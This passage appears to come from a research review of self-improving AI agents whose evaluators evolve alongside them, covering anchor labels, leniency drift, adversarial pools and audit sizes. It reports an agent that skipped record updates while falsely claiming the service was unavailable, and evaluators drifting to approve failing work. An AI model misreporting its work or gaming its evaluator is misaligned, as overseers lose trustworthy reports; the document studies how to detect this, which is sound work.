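A challenger would need 15 correct answers in a row to overtake the reviewer with 52 out of 57. The bottom row shows roughly what an evaluator that approves everything would score on this evenly split set of papers. Such an evaluator could almost never replace an informative one.

The rule still allows an evaluator to become more lenient if that brings it closer to the labels. In a run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises, the code reviewer's anchors were proposed code changes that people had accepted or rejected. The first promoted reviewer had instructions to prefer a pass when the evidence was balanced. The next could fail a change only by naming a specific case that remained broken, and the third had instructions not to invent problems from missing context. Each of these reviewers had outscored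 its predecessor on the anchors, though someone reading only the prompts might have suspected drift towards approval.

### What the guarantee covers

Let Q be the share of all the anchors that an evaluator would label correctly. If the system measured Q exactly, every replacement would raise it. In practice the system has only an estimate, b. If every estimate is within η of the true value, then

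Q(new) ≥ b(new) − η ≥ b(old) − η ≥ Q(old) − 2η

The middle step holds because the new evaluator had the highest estimate. The other two steps each allow for an error of up to η.

This guarantee is weak when records are short, because the cautious estimate can then be well below the true accuracy. If the reviewer with 52 correct out of 57 had a true accuracy of 0.90, its estimate would be about 0.07 too low. Under the formula, with η at 0.07, a new evaluator could be 14 percentage points worse than the old one. Small losses could also add up over several replacements. Grading more anchors reduces η and makes both problems less likely.

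The guarantee also covers only the anchor objective, so it does not limit how much bad work the evaluator approves elsewhere. Iacob and colleagues saw this in a run on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, where one agent wrote patches and another reviewed them. The reviewer's anchors were patches that had passed or failed their tests, so the labels were objective but did not come from people.

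The system replaced the reviewer 11 times, and the anchor score rose from 0.03 to 0.48. These seem to be cautious estimates, so a score of 0.48 does not necessarily mean that the reviewer was worse than guessing. Yet every promoted reviewer before the last accepted between 82% and 100% of the coder's failing patches. The second-to-last reviewer had an anchor score of 0.36, up from 0.22 for the one before it, but it accepted 92% of both passing and failing patches. It therefore showed no ability to tell them apart, although this result rests on only 25 failing patches.

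The final reviewer did better. It applied each patch to a scratch copy of the code before judging it. The comparison below uses the 337 patches that this reviewer and an earlier one both judged.

| Reviewer | Passing patches accepted | Failing patches accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviewers | 89% | 85% | 0.04 |
| Final reviewer | 47% | 19% | 0.28 |

Even this reviewer rejected more than half of the correct patches.

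The best coder in the run appeared after three replacements, when the reviewers were still accepting over 90% of failing patches. At low reasoning effort, it solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks, compared with 21 for a search without an evolving reviewer. The reviewer's verdicts can't explain much of that gain. The search also ran tests on the coder's patches, and most of the accepted edits changed code that the coder and reviewer shared, so efforts to improve the reviewer may have improved the coder too.

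### Testing reviewers on what their predecessor accepted

To bring the agent's own work into the test, the Red Queen Gödel Machine can use an adversarial pool. When it replaces an evaluator, it collects the outputs that the old evaluator had accepted, and later challengers get credit for rejecting them:

score = 1/2·(accuracy on good anchors) + 1/4·(accuracy on bad anchors) + 1/4·(share of the pool rejected)

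An evaluator that approves everything scores 1/2, as does one that rejects everything, so the weights favor neither extreme.

Nobody labels the pool, and the formula treats everything in it as bad, including any work the old evaluator was right to accept. The system also rebuilds the pool at each replacement, so an old trick can drop out of the test. Each rebuild also changes the objective, which weakens the guarantee. The lower bound falls by a further δ, the most that a change of pool can move any evaluator's score. The pool has a weight of 1/4, so δ can be as large as 0.25.

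Iacob and colleagues used the pool to correct a reviewer's leniency towards AI-written papers. Their baseline reviewer came from a search that never replaced its evaluator. It accepted papers from three AI writers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate for human papers. The table compares this baseline with the reviewer selected with the help of the pool. The true and false pass rates follow from the published accuracy and acceptance rates on 100 held-out human papers, half of which people had accepted.

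| | Baseline reviewer | Reviewer chosen with the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on human papers | 88% | 80% |
| Human papers accepted | 45% | 32% |
| True pass rate | about 83% | 62% |
| False pass rate | about 7% | 2% |
| AI papers accepted, by writer | 64%, 81%, 86% | 10%, 29%, 31% |

The new reviewer accepted papers from two of the AI writers about as often as it accepted human papers, which was the aim. But it also rejected many more good human papers, and its discrimination on human papers fell from about 0.76 to 0.60. The pool may not have caused the whole loss. Reviewers from the same search were 84% accurate before the pool affected the choice, and with only 100 test papers, some of the difference may be due to chance.

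Equal acceptance rates are also a doubtful target, because no human judged the AI papers. If those papers were worse than the human ones, a reviewer that accepted both at the same rate would still be too lenient towards the AI papers.

The pool worked by changing which reviewer won. The instructions for both the strict reviewer and the one it replaced had appeared early in the search. The strict reviewer's instructions required a paper to meet all of several standards and warned against being swayed by fluent writing. The other reviewer's instructions called for a balanced overall judgment.

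### What the ablations can and cannot show

Iacob and colleagues also did three runs of the paper-writing search with parts of the mechanism switched off, using the weaker Nemotron 3 Super model. The system could still replace the reviewer in these runs.

| Run | Reviewer's accuracy on anchors | Papers accepted by the run's own reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.0 ± 10.3% | 90.1 ± 3.5% |
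| No adversarial pool | 91.2 ± 7.4% | 89.5 ± 13.7% |
| No erasure of old grades | 92.9 ± 10.8% | 90.0 ± 10.7% |

All three reviewers exceeded the 78.2% accuracy of the frozen reviewer that accepted all 75 papers. Replacing the reviewer therefore seems to help, although the comparison favors the promoted reviewers because the system chose them for their scores on these anchors. The three accuracy figures are too close, and their intervals too wide, to show whether the pool or the erasure made the reviewer more accurate.

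The writers' pass rates were still about 90%. Each run used its own reviewer and nobody checked the papers, so these rates don't show how good the writing was.

A comparison on mathematical proofs used more human labels. Four graders, each from a different search, marked the same 548 human-graded proofs for 20 problems. In the control search, the code for writing proofs and the code for grading them could both evolve, but the evaluator that guided the search stayed fixed.

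| Search | Agreement with human grades | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 67.3% | 57.6–76.9% |
| Control with a fixed search evaluator | 65.7% | 55.9–75.1% |
| No adversarial pool | 58.8% | 47.6–69.8% |
| No evaluator replacement | 56.0% | 44.7–67.2% |

The full system's lead over the control is much smaller than the uncertainty. Neither the control nor the search without replacement changed its guiding evaluator, yet their results differ by almost 10 points. This gap is larger than the pool's apparent benefit, so chance differences between searches could explain much of the pattern.

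None of the runs removed the anchors, so the ablations of replacement, the pool and erasure can't show what would happen without those labels. Double Ratchet's collapse without its anchor guards is more direct evidence on that question. Iacob and colleagues warn that weak, noisy or biased anchors would let evaluators drift from one epoch to the next.

### DynamicRubric's two rewards

DynamicRubric, the system in *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric*, rewards its evaluator both for separating the agent's responses and for agreeing with a fixed ranking. For each prompt, the ranking covers seven responses that the evaluator never sees, so it can't write checklist items to fit them. A frozen model applies the evaluator's weighted checklist to these responses. If Sᵢ is the score of the response ranked i, the anchor reward is

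R = Σ log σ(Sᵢ − Sⱼ) / [(j − i)·2^(i − 1)], summed over all pairs with i ranked above j

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The logarithm is −0.31 if the better response scores a full point higher, −0.69 if the two tie, and −1.31 if the worse response scores a full point higher. A checklist that approved everything would produce only ties. The divisor gives the most weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, so the pair ranked first and second counts 32 times as much as the pair ranked sixth and seventh.

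The rankings come from Nectar, a public dataset associated with research on training models with AI feedback. The reward therefore ties the evaluator to a fixed outside standard, but that standard may reflect another model's preferences more than people's.

The paper also gives a lower bound on the average gap between the evaluator's scores for better and worse responses:

average gap ≥ c₁·(separation reward) + c₂·(anchor reward) + remainder

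where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Raising either reward therefore raises the bound, but only under a condition that the paper assumes and does not test. Some checklist items may separate responses in the wrong direction, or separate too few of the pairs that matter. The condition is that agreement with the ranked responses keeps these errors under control. It could fail if the agent developed a new fault that none of the ranked responses contained. The evaluator could then agree with the ranking more closely while favoring the faulty responses. The remainder can also be negative, so the bound does not guarantee that better responses score higher.

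Training without the anchor reward reduced accuracy only slightly, and the loss came mainly from one of the six benchmarks. The loss may have been so small partly because the evaluator's prompt requires every item to be worded so that "yes" means a good response. With that instruction, a model that can already recognise good answers can tell which direction is better even without a ranking.

Another experiment compared two ways of continuing an evaluator's training after the agent's first round of improvement. One evaluator trained on the new agent's responses, and another continued with the old agent's. The first improved more, while the second sometimes got worse. Training the agent with the updated evaluator also produced better results than training it with the previous evaluator on all four open-ended writing benchmarks. The anchor reward stayed on throughout, so these results support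 keeping an evaluator up to date but don't show that its anchors can be removed.

Tencent's WeChat uses a model trained with DynamicRubric to answer search queries. Its developers can refresh the ranked examples to correct the evaluator's direction. In an online trial, the new model increased searches, time spent and positive user behavior. These results come from real users, although people may also spend more time with appealing but wrong answers.

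### What DUET and DecoEvo reward

DUET, which uses labels only for selection and stopping, gives its grader no numerical reward. Instead, a language model decides which grading habits to add or change. It is instructed not to judge progress by comparing scores across rounds, because different versions of the grader produced those scores. The Red Queen Gödel Machine erases old grades for the same reason.

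Gao and colleagues tested the grader on pairs of outputs in which a benchmark's own evaluator had identified the better one. The grader scored each output separately. It got full credit for scoring the better one higher and half credit for a tie, so a grader that gave everything the same score would get 50%.

| Type of task | Pairs | Initial grader | After DUET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions | 78 | 67.9% | 75.0% |
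| Professional work with spreadsheets | 34 | 68.4% | 78.5% |
| Customer service | 25 | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| Spreadsheet editing | 95 | 71.9% | 72.8% |

The gain on financial questions depended on how the system chose its training tasks. DUET normally returns to tasks whose scores have recently changed the most. When it went through the tasks in a fixed order instead, the final grader scored 62.7%, worse than the one it started with. An agent can also improve without its evaluator improving. With GPT-5.6 Sol in place of Claude Opus 4.8, the customer-service agent's success rate rose from 83.3% to 89.6%, while its grader fell from 74.1% to 73.6%.

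This test also can't detect a general drift towards leniency. If a grader added the same amount to every score, the order of the outputs would stay the same, so the test result would too.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DecoEvo*, set explicit targets for the evaluator but use no human labels during the search. Their evaluator consists of written principles for producing a rubric for each question. Two audits decide whether to keep a revision:

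- The coverage audit asks a language model how well the rubric covers what the question requires. The model sees neither the agent's response nor its score.
- The discrimination audit uses pairs of responses that the current rubric scores almost equally. A language model chooses the better response before it sees the rubric. The revised rubric should then score that response higher by a set margin.

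A revision has to improve on at least one audit without doing noticeably worse on the other. A rubric that approved everything would not separate any of the pairs. Neither audit uses the agent's overall score, so making the rubric easier does not help a revision pass.

*DecoEvo* also tests what happens when a system chooses its evaluator by the agent's score. The evidence that this is dangerous is otherwise mostly theoretical. In one control, the system generated revisions of the evaluator in the same way but kept those that raised the agent's score. The table shows the agents' results on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical questions, as scored by its official grader.

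| Which revisions of the rubric principles the system kept | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 39.9 | 43.0 |
| Those that raised the agent's score | 40.3 | 38.9 | 41.5 |
| All, without a check | 42.4 | 39.1 | 42.5 |
| Those that passed the audits | 45.3 | 41.5 | 45.2 |

Choosing revisions by the agent's score worked less well than keeping all of them, though by only 0.2 points on Qwen3-4B. Across five benchmarks and three models, this control did worse than a fixed set of principles in 13 of 15 cases, and in seven it did worse than an agent with no optimisation.

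The rubrics also got worse. Chen and colleagues compared them with the official HealthBench criteria, using a measure that penalises both missing and unnecessary items. With GPT-4o, the fixed principles scored 44.6%, the ones chosen by the agent's score 38.3%, and the audited ones 56.9%. In the control, the agent still scored 89.1 out of 100 under its own rubrics at the end, even though its official score had fallen from its peak.

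This is good evidence that choosing evaluators by the agent's score is harmful, but the evaluator did not come to approve everything. Most of the losses were only a point or two, and 89.1 is well short of 100. The rubrics also kept changing, so we can't tell from the internal score how much more lenient they became.

The audits have weaknesses too. The agent, the rubric writer, the judge and the auditor all used the same underlying model, so a mistake that this model can't recognise could pass both audits. The discrimination audit examines only near ties, so it would never select a pair in which the worse response scored much higher under the rubric.

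## How many reference examples are needed, and which ones?

Five outputs known to be bad are enough to show that an evaluator has started approving everything. It takes about 35 such outputs to notice reliably that the false pass rate has doubled from 20% to 40%. Estimating the quality of an agent's work to within five percentage points often takes several hundred labels. A set containing only excellent work and obvious failures can miss a moderate drift towards leniency.

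### What a small set can detect

An evaluator that catches half of all bad outputs will approve all five of five bad reference examples only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). If an evaluator approves all five, it probably misses well over half of bad outputs.

Smaller changes are much harder to detect. The table below assumes an original false pass rate of 20%. For each set size, the alarm threshold is the lowest one that keeps the chance of a false alarm under 5%.

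| Bad anchors | Alarm if at least this many pass | Chance of alarm if the rate is still 20% | If it is now 40% | If it is now 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.7% | 9% | 99% |
| 10 | 5 | 3.3% | 37% | over 99% |
| 20 | 8 | 3.2% | 58% | over 99% |
| 35 | 12 | 3.4% | 80% | over 99% |

Developers need at least 35 bad anchors to have an 80% chance of detecting the change while keeping false alarms under 5%. This assumes the original 20% is known. If they had to estimate the old and new rates on two separate sets, they would need about 64 bad anchors in each. The false-alarm figures are for a single check, so a team that tests after every revision needs a sequential test like Li's.

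High accuracy on a few anchors is weak evidence that an evaluator is reliable. If an evaluator labels 9 of 10 correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from 55.5% to 99.7%. The lower end is barely above the 50% that an evaluator would score by approving everything in a set split evenly between acceptable and unacceptable examples.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends at least 30 human labels and sets a minimum of 15, below which the accompanying software reports no statistics. The minimum is a judgment call, based loosely on simulations. Arawjo also warns against using an evaluator's raw scores just because it agrees closely with people. In simulations that compared AI systems on numeric scores, false findings were most common when the evaluator's agreement with people was "almost perfect".

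Estimating how much of an agent's work is good takes more labels than detecting a collapse. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels bring the 95% interval below 10 percentage points in width. The evaluator in that example approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and it passes 30% of the agent's work overall, so the corrected share of good work is zero. The interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero. If half the work were good, reaching the same width with this evaluator would take about 640 labels, split evenly between good and bad examples.

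### Bad and borderline examples

A random sample of an agent's work may contain very few bad outputs. In Jain and colleagues' student-feedback data, only about 7.5% of the feedback was bad, so a random sample of 40 items would contain about three bad ones. Finding 35 bad ones would require labelling roughly 470 items. Their experts spent an estimated 200 hours labelling about 5,000 items from five models, or about 2.4 minutes per item. At that speed, 470 items would take about 19 hours.

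Developers can find bad examples faster by looking where bad outputs are common, such as in the work of older versions of the agent. They can also plant mistakes in good work. But they shouldn't take all their bad examples from outputs that the evaluator rejected. The evaluator already catches those, so its measured false pass rate would be close to zero however much bad work it approved elsewhere.

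Good examples are necessary too, because they reveal an evaluator that has become too strict. The best mix depends on the purpose of the set. For detecting leniency, only the bad examples count. For correcting a pass rate, the variance formula given earlier implies that the estimate is most precise when

bad anchors ÷ good anchors = (1 − q)·√(f(1 − f)) ÷ [q·√(t(1 − t))]

With t = 0.90 and f = 0.30, about 60% of the anchors should be bad if half the agent's work is good, but only about one in seven should be bad if 90% of the work is good. Developers don't know these rates in advance, so Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten good and ten bad anchors, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two.

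An anchor set also needs borderline cases. Suppose an evaluator scores work out of 100, passes anything with at least 60, and then becomes five points more generous. A bad output that used to score 57 now passes, but one that used to score 10 still fails. A set of only obvious failures would show no change in verdicts. Recording the scores as well as the verdicts helps, because every item's score may change before any verdict does.

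*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide for management researchers who use language models to label data, suggests a default audit set of 100 items: 60% typical cases, 30% near a boundary and 10% unusual. It also recommends including items with misleading surface features, such as a long, polished answer that is wrong. Such a set is good for detecting change in an evaluator, but it doesn't give error rates for ordinary work. An evaluator may pass 40% of borderline bad items but only 10% of the bad outputs an agent usually produces, so correcting the agent's pass rate with the 40% figure would give the wrong result.

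The guide advises researchers to decide in advance when to revert to the previous setup, such as when Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, changes by more than 0.05. If half of the 100 items are good and half are bad, a net change of three verdicts is enough to trigger this rule, so a team using it should expect some false alarms.

### Separate sets for revision, selection and audit

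Revising an evaluator, choosing between versions and auditing the winner each require a separate set of reference examples. Suppose a search produces 20 evaluators, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them on ten reference examples. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 90% chance that at least one gets all ten right. That evaluator's accuracy on new examples would still be about 80%.

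Selection can go wrong with larger sets as well. *Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging* (2026) tested new ways for a language model to choose the better of two responses. It compared each method with the best existing one on 136 examples, then tested the three most promising on another 238.

| Method | Lead on the first 136 examples | Lead on the next 238 |
|---|---|---|
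| Checking individual claims | +2.2 points | −14.3 points |
| Scoring each response separately | +5.9 points | −5.0 points |
| Comparing with an independently written solution | +3.7 points | +6.3 points |

Two of the three apparent improvements turned into losses. Only one method led on both sets, and neither lead was statistically significant.

Wahi saw a similar gap after tuning a judge of software quality on 15 codebases. The judge matched the reference score exactly on 80% of those 15, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. The full set included the 15 tuning examples, so the 51.9% overstates how well the judge did on new codebases. If its scores on those 15 stayed the same, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

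A separate audit set is of limited use if it is tiny. Most of Wahi's held-out sets had four to eight cases, and Wahi compares their results to a smoke alarm rather than a measurement. On the largest suite, one round of changes raised the agent's pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi regards this as evidence that the improvement was general, but the held-out gain was only two cases.

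### Three calibration procedures

*Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* tests how much an expert could help by grading ten early tasks, using benchmark results in place of the expert's grades. The evaluator consists of a few checks that the agent's own model wrote. A program uses six of the labelled tasks to propose changes to it. The program can drop a check, change whether failing a check is enough to fail the task, or change how the scores combine and what total counts as a pass. It accepts a proposal only if agreement with the other four labels improves and neither false passes nor false fails increase.

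| Type of task | Agreement before | Agreement with the proposal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 100% | 75% | Rejected |
| Retail customer service | 66.7% | 83.3% | Accepted |
| Telecom customer service | 100% | 100% | Original kept |
| Tasks using apps, standard | 100% | 100% | Original kept |
| Tasks using apps, harder | 100% | 100% | Original kept |

The program accepted only the retail proposal, which removed a check on whether the agent had followed company policy. The retail percentages are multiples of one sixth, so they can't be results on four tasks. They may come from the six tasks used to make the proposal, in which case they would not be independent evidence for it.

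Calibration raised the agent's overall success rate from 82.4% to 84.4% and did not reduce success in any of the five repeats. But the labels had changed only one of the five evaluators. The uncalibrated system also designed new evaluators for each repeat, so the labels may not account for the whole gain.

In later runs on 104 retail tasks, the calibrated evaluator approved about 75% of the successful attempts and 53% of the failed ones, a discrimination of only 0.22. Four ordinary tasks could easily have missed this weakness. The agent succeeded at about 83% of retail tasks on its first attempt, so there was a roughly even chance that four random tasks would include no failures and therefore reveal no false passes.

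Wahi's judge rated codebases from 1 to 5. Over six rounds, Wahi compared the judge's ratings with the reference scores, studied the mismatches and changed the judge's instructions.

| Round | Change | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
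| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score, not after | 28 | 0.57 |

The only clear improvement came from making the judge write its reasons before its score. Wahi concludes that constraining the form of the output works better than adding advice about what to value. This is plausible, but the last version matched only three more codebases than the first, and Wahi ran each version once.

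Most of the reference scores also came from a model, which was tuned to agree with senior engineers and scored 39 of the codebases. The engineers scored the other 15. An improvement in this test may therefore mean that one model now agrees more with another.

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, put more work into the labels and set the standard before tuning their judges of AI-written answers about the news. They interviewed senior experts about how they assess such answers and turned the experts' reasoning into written standards. Other experts then applied the standards independently, which tested whether people could use them consistently.

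The measure of consistency was Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The target was at least 0.67. If experts agreed less than that, Goldfarb and colleagues looked for ambiguities in the standards and revised them. Once the standards were final, they changed only the judge and left the labels fixed. They tuned the judge on one set of labelled answers and tested it on another.

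| What the experts judged | Alpha, tuning set | Alpha, test set | Judge's F1 on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Political neutrality | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political bias | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

F1 combines the share of a judge's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and its maximum is 1. The sets ranged from about 60 to 230 items. State-controlled sources were rare in the test set, so a few disagreements had a large effect on alpha, and its 95% interval ran from 0.52 to 0.83. For this reason, Goldfarb and colleagues recommend including extra examples of rare categories.

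In the same study, two coding agents built judges of source quality without expert labels. Agreement with the experts about which sources were bad, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.79 for the expert-guided judge and 0.03 and 0.30 for the agents' judges. However, the agents had only a brief task description and one chance to revise. They lacked the written standards as well as the labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much the labels contributed.

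### When people disagree

Borderline examples help detect drift, but experts are also most likely to disagree about them. Goldfarb and colleagues ask a senior expert to settle ordinary disagreements. When experts disagree for good reasons that clearer standards would not resolve, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. The researchers acknowledge that a single final label hides real ambiguity, and they plan to record that ambiguity in future.

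Keeping each expert's vote would be a simple improvement. If six of ten experts approve an answer, an evaluator that rejects it hasn't clearly made a mistake. The item can still help detect drift if the evaluator used to reject it and now approves it. But it should count for less than a unanimous item when developers judge the evaluator's accuracy.

Too few human labels per item can also make evaluators look worse than they are. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compared the judgments of a panel of 32 language models with human labels, using items that each had 100 labels. It measured the panel's "effective size", which falls when the judges share errors. In three sets of results, the effective size was between 4.2 and 6.5 when the reference used all 100 labels, but between 3.4 and 4.4 when it used only five per item. An error in the reference counts against every judge at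 once, so it looks like a mistake they all share.

Some labels are wrong. In one of Wahi's systems, software converted contract reviewers' comments into labels. If certain text was missing, the software marked a clause as acceptable, even when the reviewer had described a violation. The agent correctly reported that one contract lacked required tax clauses, but the faulty label made the report count as a false alarm, so the system deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. A person should therefore recheck an anchor before anyone changes a system to agree with it, particularly if the agent or evaluator gives a good reason for its answer.

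### Should anchors ever change?

Anchors can become less useful even if their labels are correct. Dietz argues this in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* for search engines and systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its ratings of existing systems' outputs with human ratings. If the judge does well, developers start to use it inside new systems, for instance to reorder search results. This can produce real improvements, which human raters confirm. But the new systems increasingly produce outputs that the judge rates highly, so its agreement with people about older outputs no longer shows that it can judge the new ones.

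Dietz argues that varying the prompts or using several judges won't solve this, because developers can build those methods into their systems too. They can't do the same with human judgment, so people need to label current outputs in every evaluation cycle. New material also avoids the risk that old test items have leaked into a model's training data.

This position paper does not measure how quickly labels go out of date, but other evidence supports the concern. In Fiedler's biology test, labels on one model's answers gave a badly misleading correction for another's. A self-improving agent may also change its work within a single run, so a cycle of months could be far too slow.

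Li gives the opposite advice for detecting a changed judge, which is to keep the same anchor items. If developers replace some of them, the scores may change because the new items are easier. But Li accepts that anchors need refreshing when people's standards change, because the old labels no longer represent what people want.

Developers can follow both pieces of advice by keeping two sets of examples. The first stays fixed, and they re-score it with every new version of the evaluator. The second is a fresh random sample of the agent's current outputs, which people label in each cycle.

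After an audit, developers can use the fresh examples to revise the evaluator or choose between versions, but then they need new ones for the next audit. Goldfarb and colleagues use a similar mixture for their test prompts. They aim to keep 65% the same from one cycle to the next and refresh the rest.

At the speed of Jain and colleagues' experts, developers could label a fresh random sample of 30 approved outputs in a little over an hour. If none of the 30 were bad, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the approved outputs were bad. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of work where a language model's ratings predict them least well, which would be a better use of extra labelling effort. Some of the sample should remain random, though, because developers can't tell from past ratings where a new blind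 spot will appear.

When the criteria change, developers should create a new version of the frozen set and keep the old one. Suppose a company starts requiring reports to cite their sources and updates its evaluator to match. The new evaluator will reject some reports that the old labels call good, which looks like drift towards strictness. If people relabel the same reports under the new rule, developers can compare the evaluator with both sets of labels. Rejections that match the new labels reflect the new rule, while rejections of reports labelled good in both sets are mistakes.

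## Can an evaluator evolve reliably with no human labels at all?

An evaluator can improve over a short run without human labels. In the clearest case, an evaluator that had evolved without labels was better than its original version at picking successful work from the same set of attempts, so collapse is not inevitable. But some systems without hand labels still receive verdicts from hidden tests or people's decisions. Systems without any such verdicts have run for only a few rounds, or have graded work that no agent was adapting to get higher scores.

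### An evaluator that inspects the work with tools

The clearest case is Lin and colleagues' system, Verify by Doing, which completed 37.0% of AutomationBench's office tasks, compared with 33.7% for their label-free version of the Red Queen Gödel Machine. The evaluator in Verify by Doing uses tools to inspect the files and application records that the agent leaves behind, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what happened.

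In one task, an agent had to send follow-up emails after a webinar and update customer records. It sent the emails but skipped the updates, claiming that the records service was unavailable, and the first evaluator accepted this claim. The system then proposed a revised evaluator that looked up the saved records. The records contained the update from a new attempt but nothing from the old one, so the claim had been false.

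The first round only produces a starting attempt. Each later round has four steps:

1. The current agent and a proposed revision each attempt the task.
2. The current evaluator and a proposed revision inspect the same attempts and report what they found.
3. A reviewer compares the two reports twice, in opposite orders. The revised evaluator takes over only if the reviewer prefers its report both times.
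4. A selector uses the winning evaluator's findings to choose the best attempt so far. The revised agent takes over only if the selector clearly prefers that agent's own new attempt.

The same language model fills every role, but the instructions for the reviewer and selector never change. An evaluator gains no obvious advantage by approving more work, because the reviewer decides which report has better evidence.

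Lin and colleagues tested two weaker versions. In one, the evaluator could still evolve but could judge only from existing records of the attempts. In the other, it could inspect the work but could not evolve. The table's other two task sets are customer-service conversations for a bank and professional documents.

| Version | Office tasks passed | Banking tasks passed | Documents, rubric score |
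|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 37.0% | 49.5% | 82.4% |
| No new inspections | 34.3% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
| Frozen evaluator | 35.4% | 47.1% | 81.1% |

New inspections seem to have mattered more than letting the evaluator evolve. On the office tasks, the system scored 2.7 points lower without new inspections and 1.6 points lower with a frozen evaluator. Results varied by almost 2 points between repeats, so the second drop could be chance, although the three versions ranked in the same order on all three task sets.

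In a separate test to isolate the evaluator, Lin and colleagues stored six attempts at each office task and had different evaluators choose one. The original evaluator chose a passing attempt on 31.2% of tasks and the evolved one on 35.8%. Both chose from the same attempts, so the difference has to come from the evaluator.

They also counted how often each system accepted a revision that lowered the agent's score. Their system accepted 45 of 419 such revisions (10.7%), and the adapted Red Queen Gödel Machine accepted 49 of 170 (28.8%). These are false pass rates for the whole acceptance procedure. There is no equivalent figure for the agent's outputs, because the evaluator helps rank them rather than passing or failing them.

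The evaluator could still misinterpret what it inspected. On one task, the system had a correct report on overdue invoices after two rounds. In the third, the evaluator mistook the time the file was saved for the date of the report, and the system replaced the correct version with a wrong one. A revision could take effect in only two of the rounds, and Lin and colleagues say they have not tested longer runs.

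### A bug detector that learns from a second model

In *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling*, Melo, Duarte and colleagues (2026) evolved a different kind of evaluator, a set of queries that search program code for security flaws. It approves code by not flagging it. An agent (Claude Sonnet 5) wrote the queries from scratch and revised them. A stronger model (Claude Opus 4.8) acted as critic, marking warnings it thought were false alarms and pointing out flaws it thought the queries had missed. Neither model saw the correct labels.

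The system kept the queries with the highest score on

score = √(p·c)

where p is the critic's estimate of the share of warnings that are right, and c is the share of the critic's suspected misses that the queries have since caught. (A small bonus for activity can add up to 5%.) Queries that flagged nothing would catch none of the suspected misses, and queries that flagged everything would produce many false alarms. Both useless extremes therefore score badly, provided that the critic is reasonably accurate.

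The test set was the OWASP Benchmark for Python, with 452 vulnerable and 778 safe pieces of code. Eight runs had a mean F1 of 0.742 and a standard deviation of 0.084. CodeQL, a widely used security tool, reached 0.70 after another agent had tuned it with the correct labels, and 0.30 with its standard settings. Flagging every item as vulnerable would score about 0.54. Six of the eight runs beat the tuned CodeQL, but the 95% confidence interval for the mean is 0.671 to 0.812, which includes CodeQL's 0.70, so the two are best regarded as equal.

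In five further runs, Melo and colleagues hid the critic's feedback from the agent. The last two rows of the table are approximate because they are calculated from the average precision and recall.

| | With the critic's feedback | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.742 | 0.713 |
| Precision (share of warnings that were right) | 0.780 | 0.642 |
| Recall (share of vulnerable code flagged) | 0.734 | 0.825 |
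| Vulnerable code approved (false pass rate) | 27% | 18% |
| Safe code flagged | 12% | 27% |

Without the feedback, the queries became stricter. They missed fewer flaws but raised more false alarms, although none of these differences was statistically significant. The agent evidently needed little help to write good queries. However, the system still used the critic's score to choose the final queries, so the experiment did not remove the critic entirely.

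The critic's advice was useful but far from perfect. The agent changed its queries to stop 665 warnings that the critic doubted. Of these, 568 were false alarms, but 97, about one in seven, were real vulnerabilities that the evaluator would now approve. When the critic pointed to a missed flaw, it was right 61% of the time.

The system did receive some outside information. The agent had access to the benchmark's 14 flaw types, and both models' training data may have included similar examples. Melo and colleagues accept that their results support a narrower claim than "without labels". The critic also stayed the same throughout, and the code did not change in response to the queries. The system was never tested against an agent that was learning to write flaws the queries would miss.

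### Evaluators built before the search begins

*VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) builds the evaluator before it starts to improve the agent. Its tasks leave a checkable result, such as reorganised files or an updated database. A language model reads the instructions for a task and describes examples of correct and incorrect results, including near misses. It then writes a program that has to tell them apart. The program stays frozen while the system searches for better ways to do the task.

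The system built evaluators for 18 of 21 PostgreSQL database tasks. Their verdicts matched those of the benchmark's checker on 115 of 120 example results. Only 22 of the examples were correct, so an evaluator that rejected everything would have matched on 98, and one that approved everything would have matched on 22.

Agreement on examples that a model invented for itself can be misleading, as Asgari and colleagues found with model-written reports. Li and colleagues therefore also tested their file-task evaluators on 122 results produced by agents. The evaluators approved 41 of the 47 correct results and 3 of the 75 incorrect ones, a discrimination of about 0.83. This is a strong result for evaluators that a model built from instructions alone, although the sample favours results that the evaluators had scored highly.

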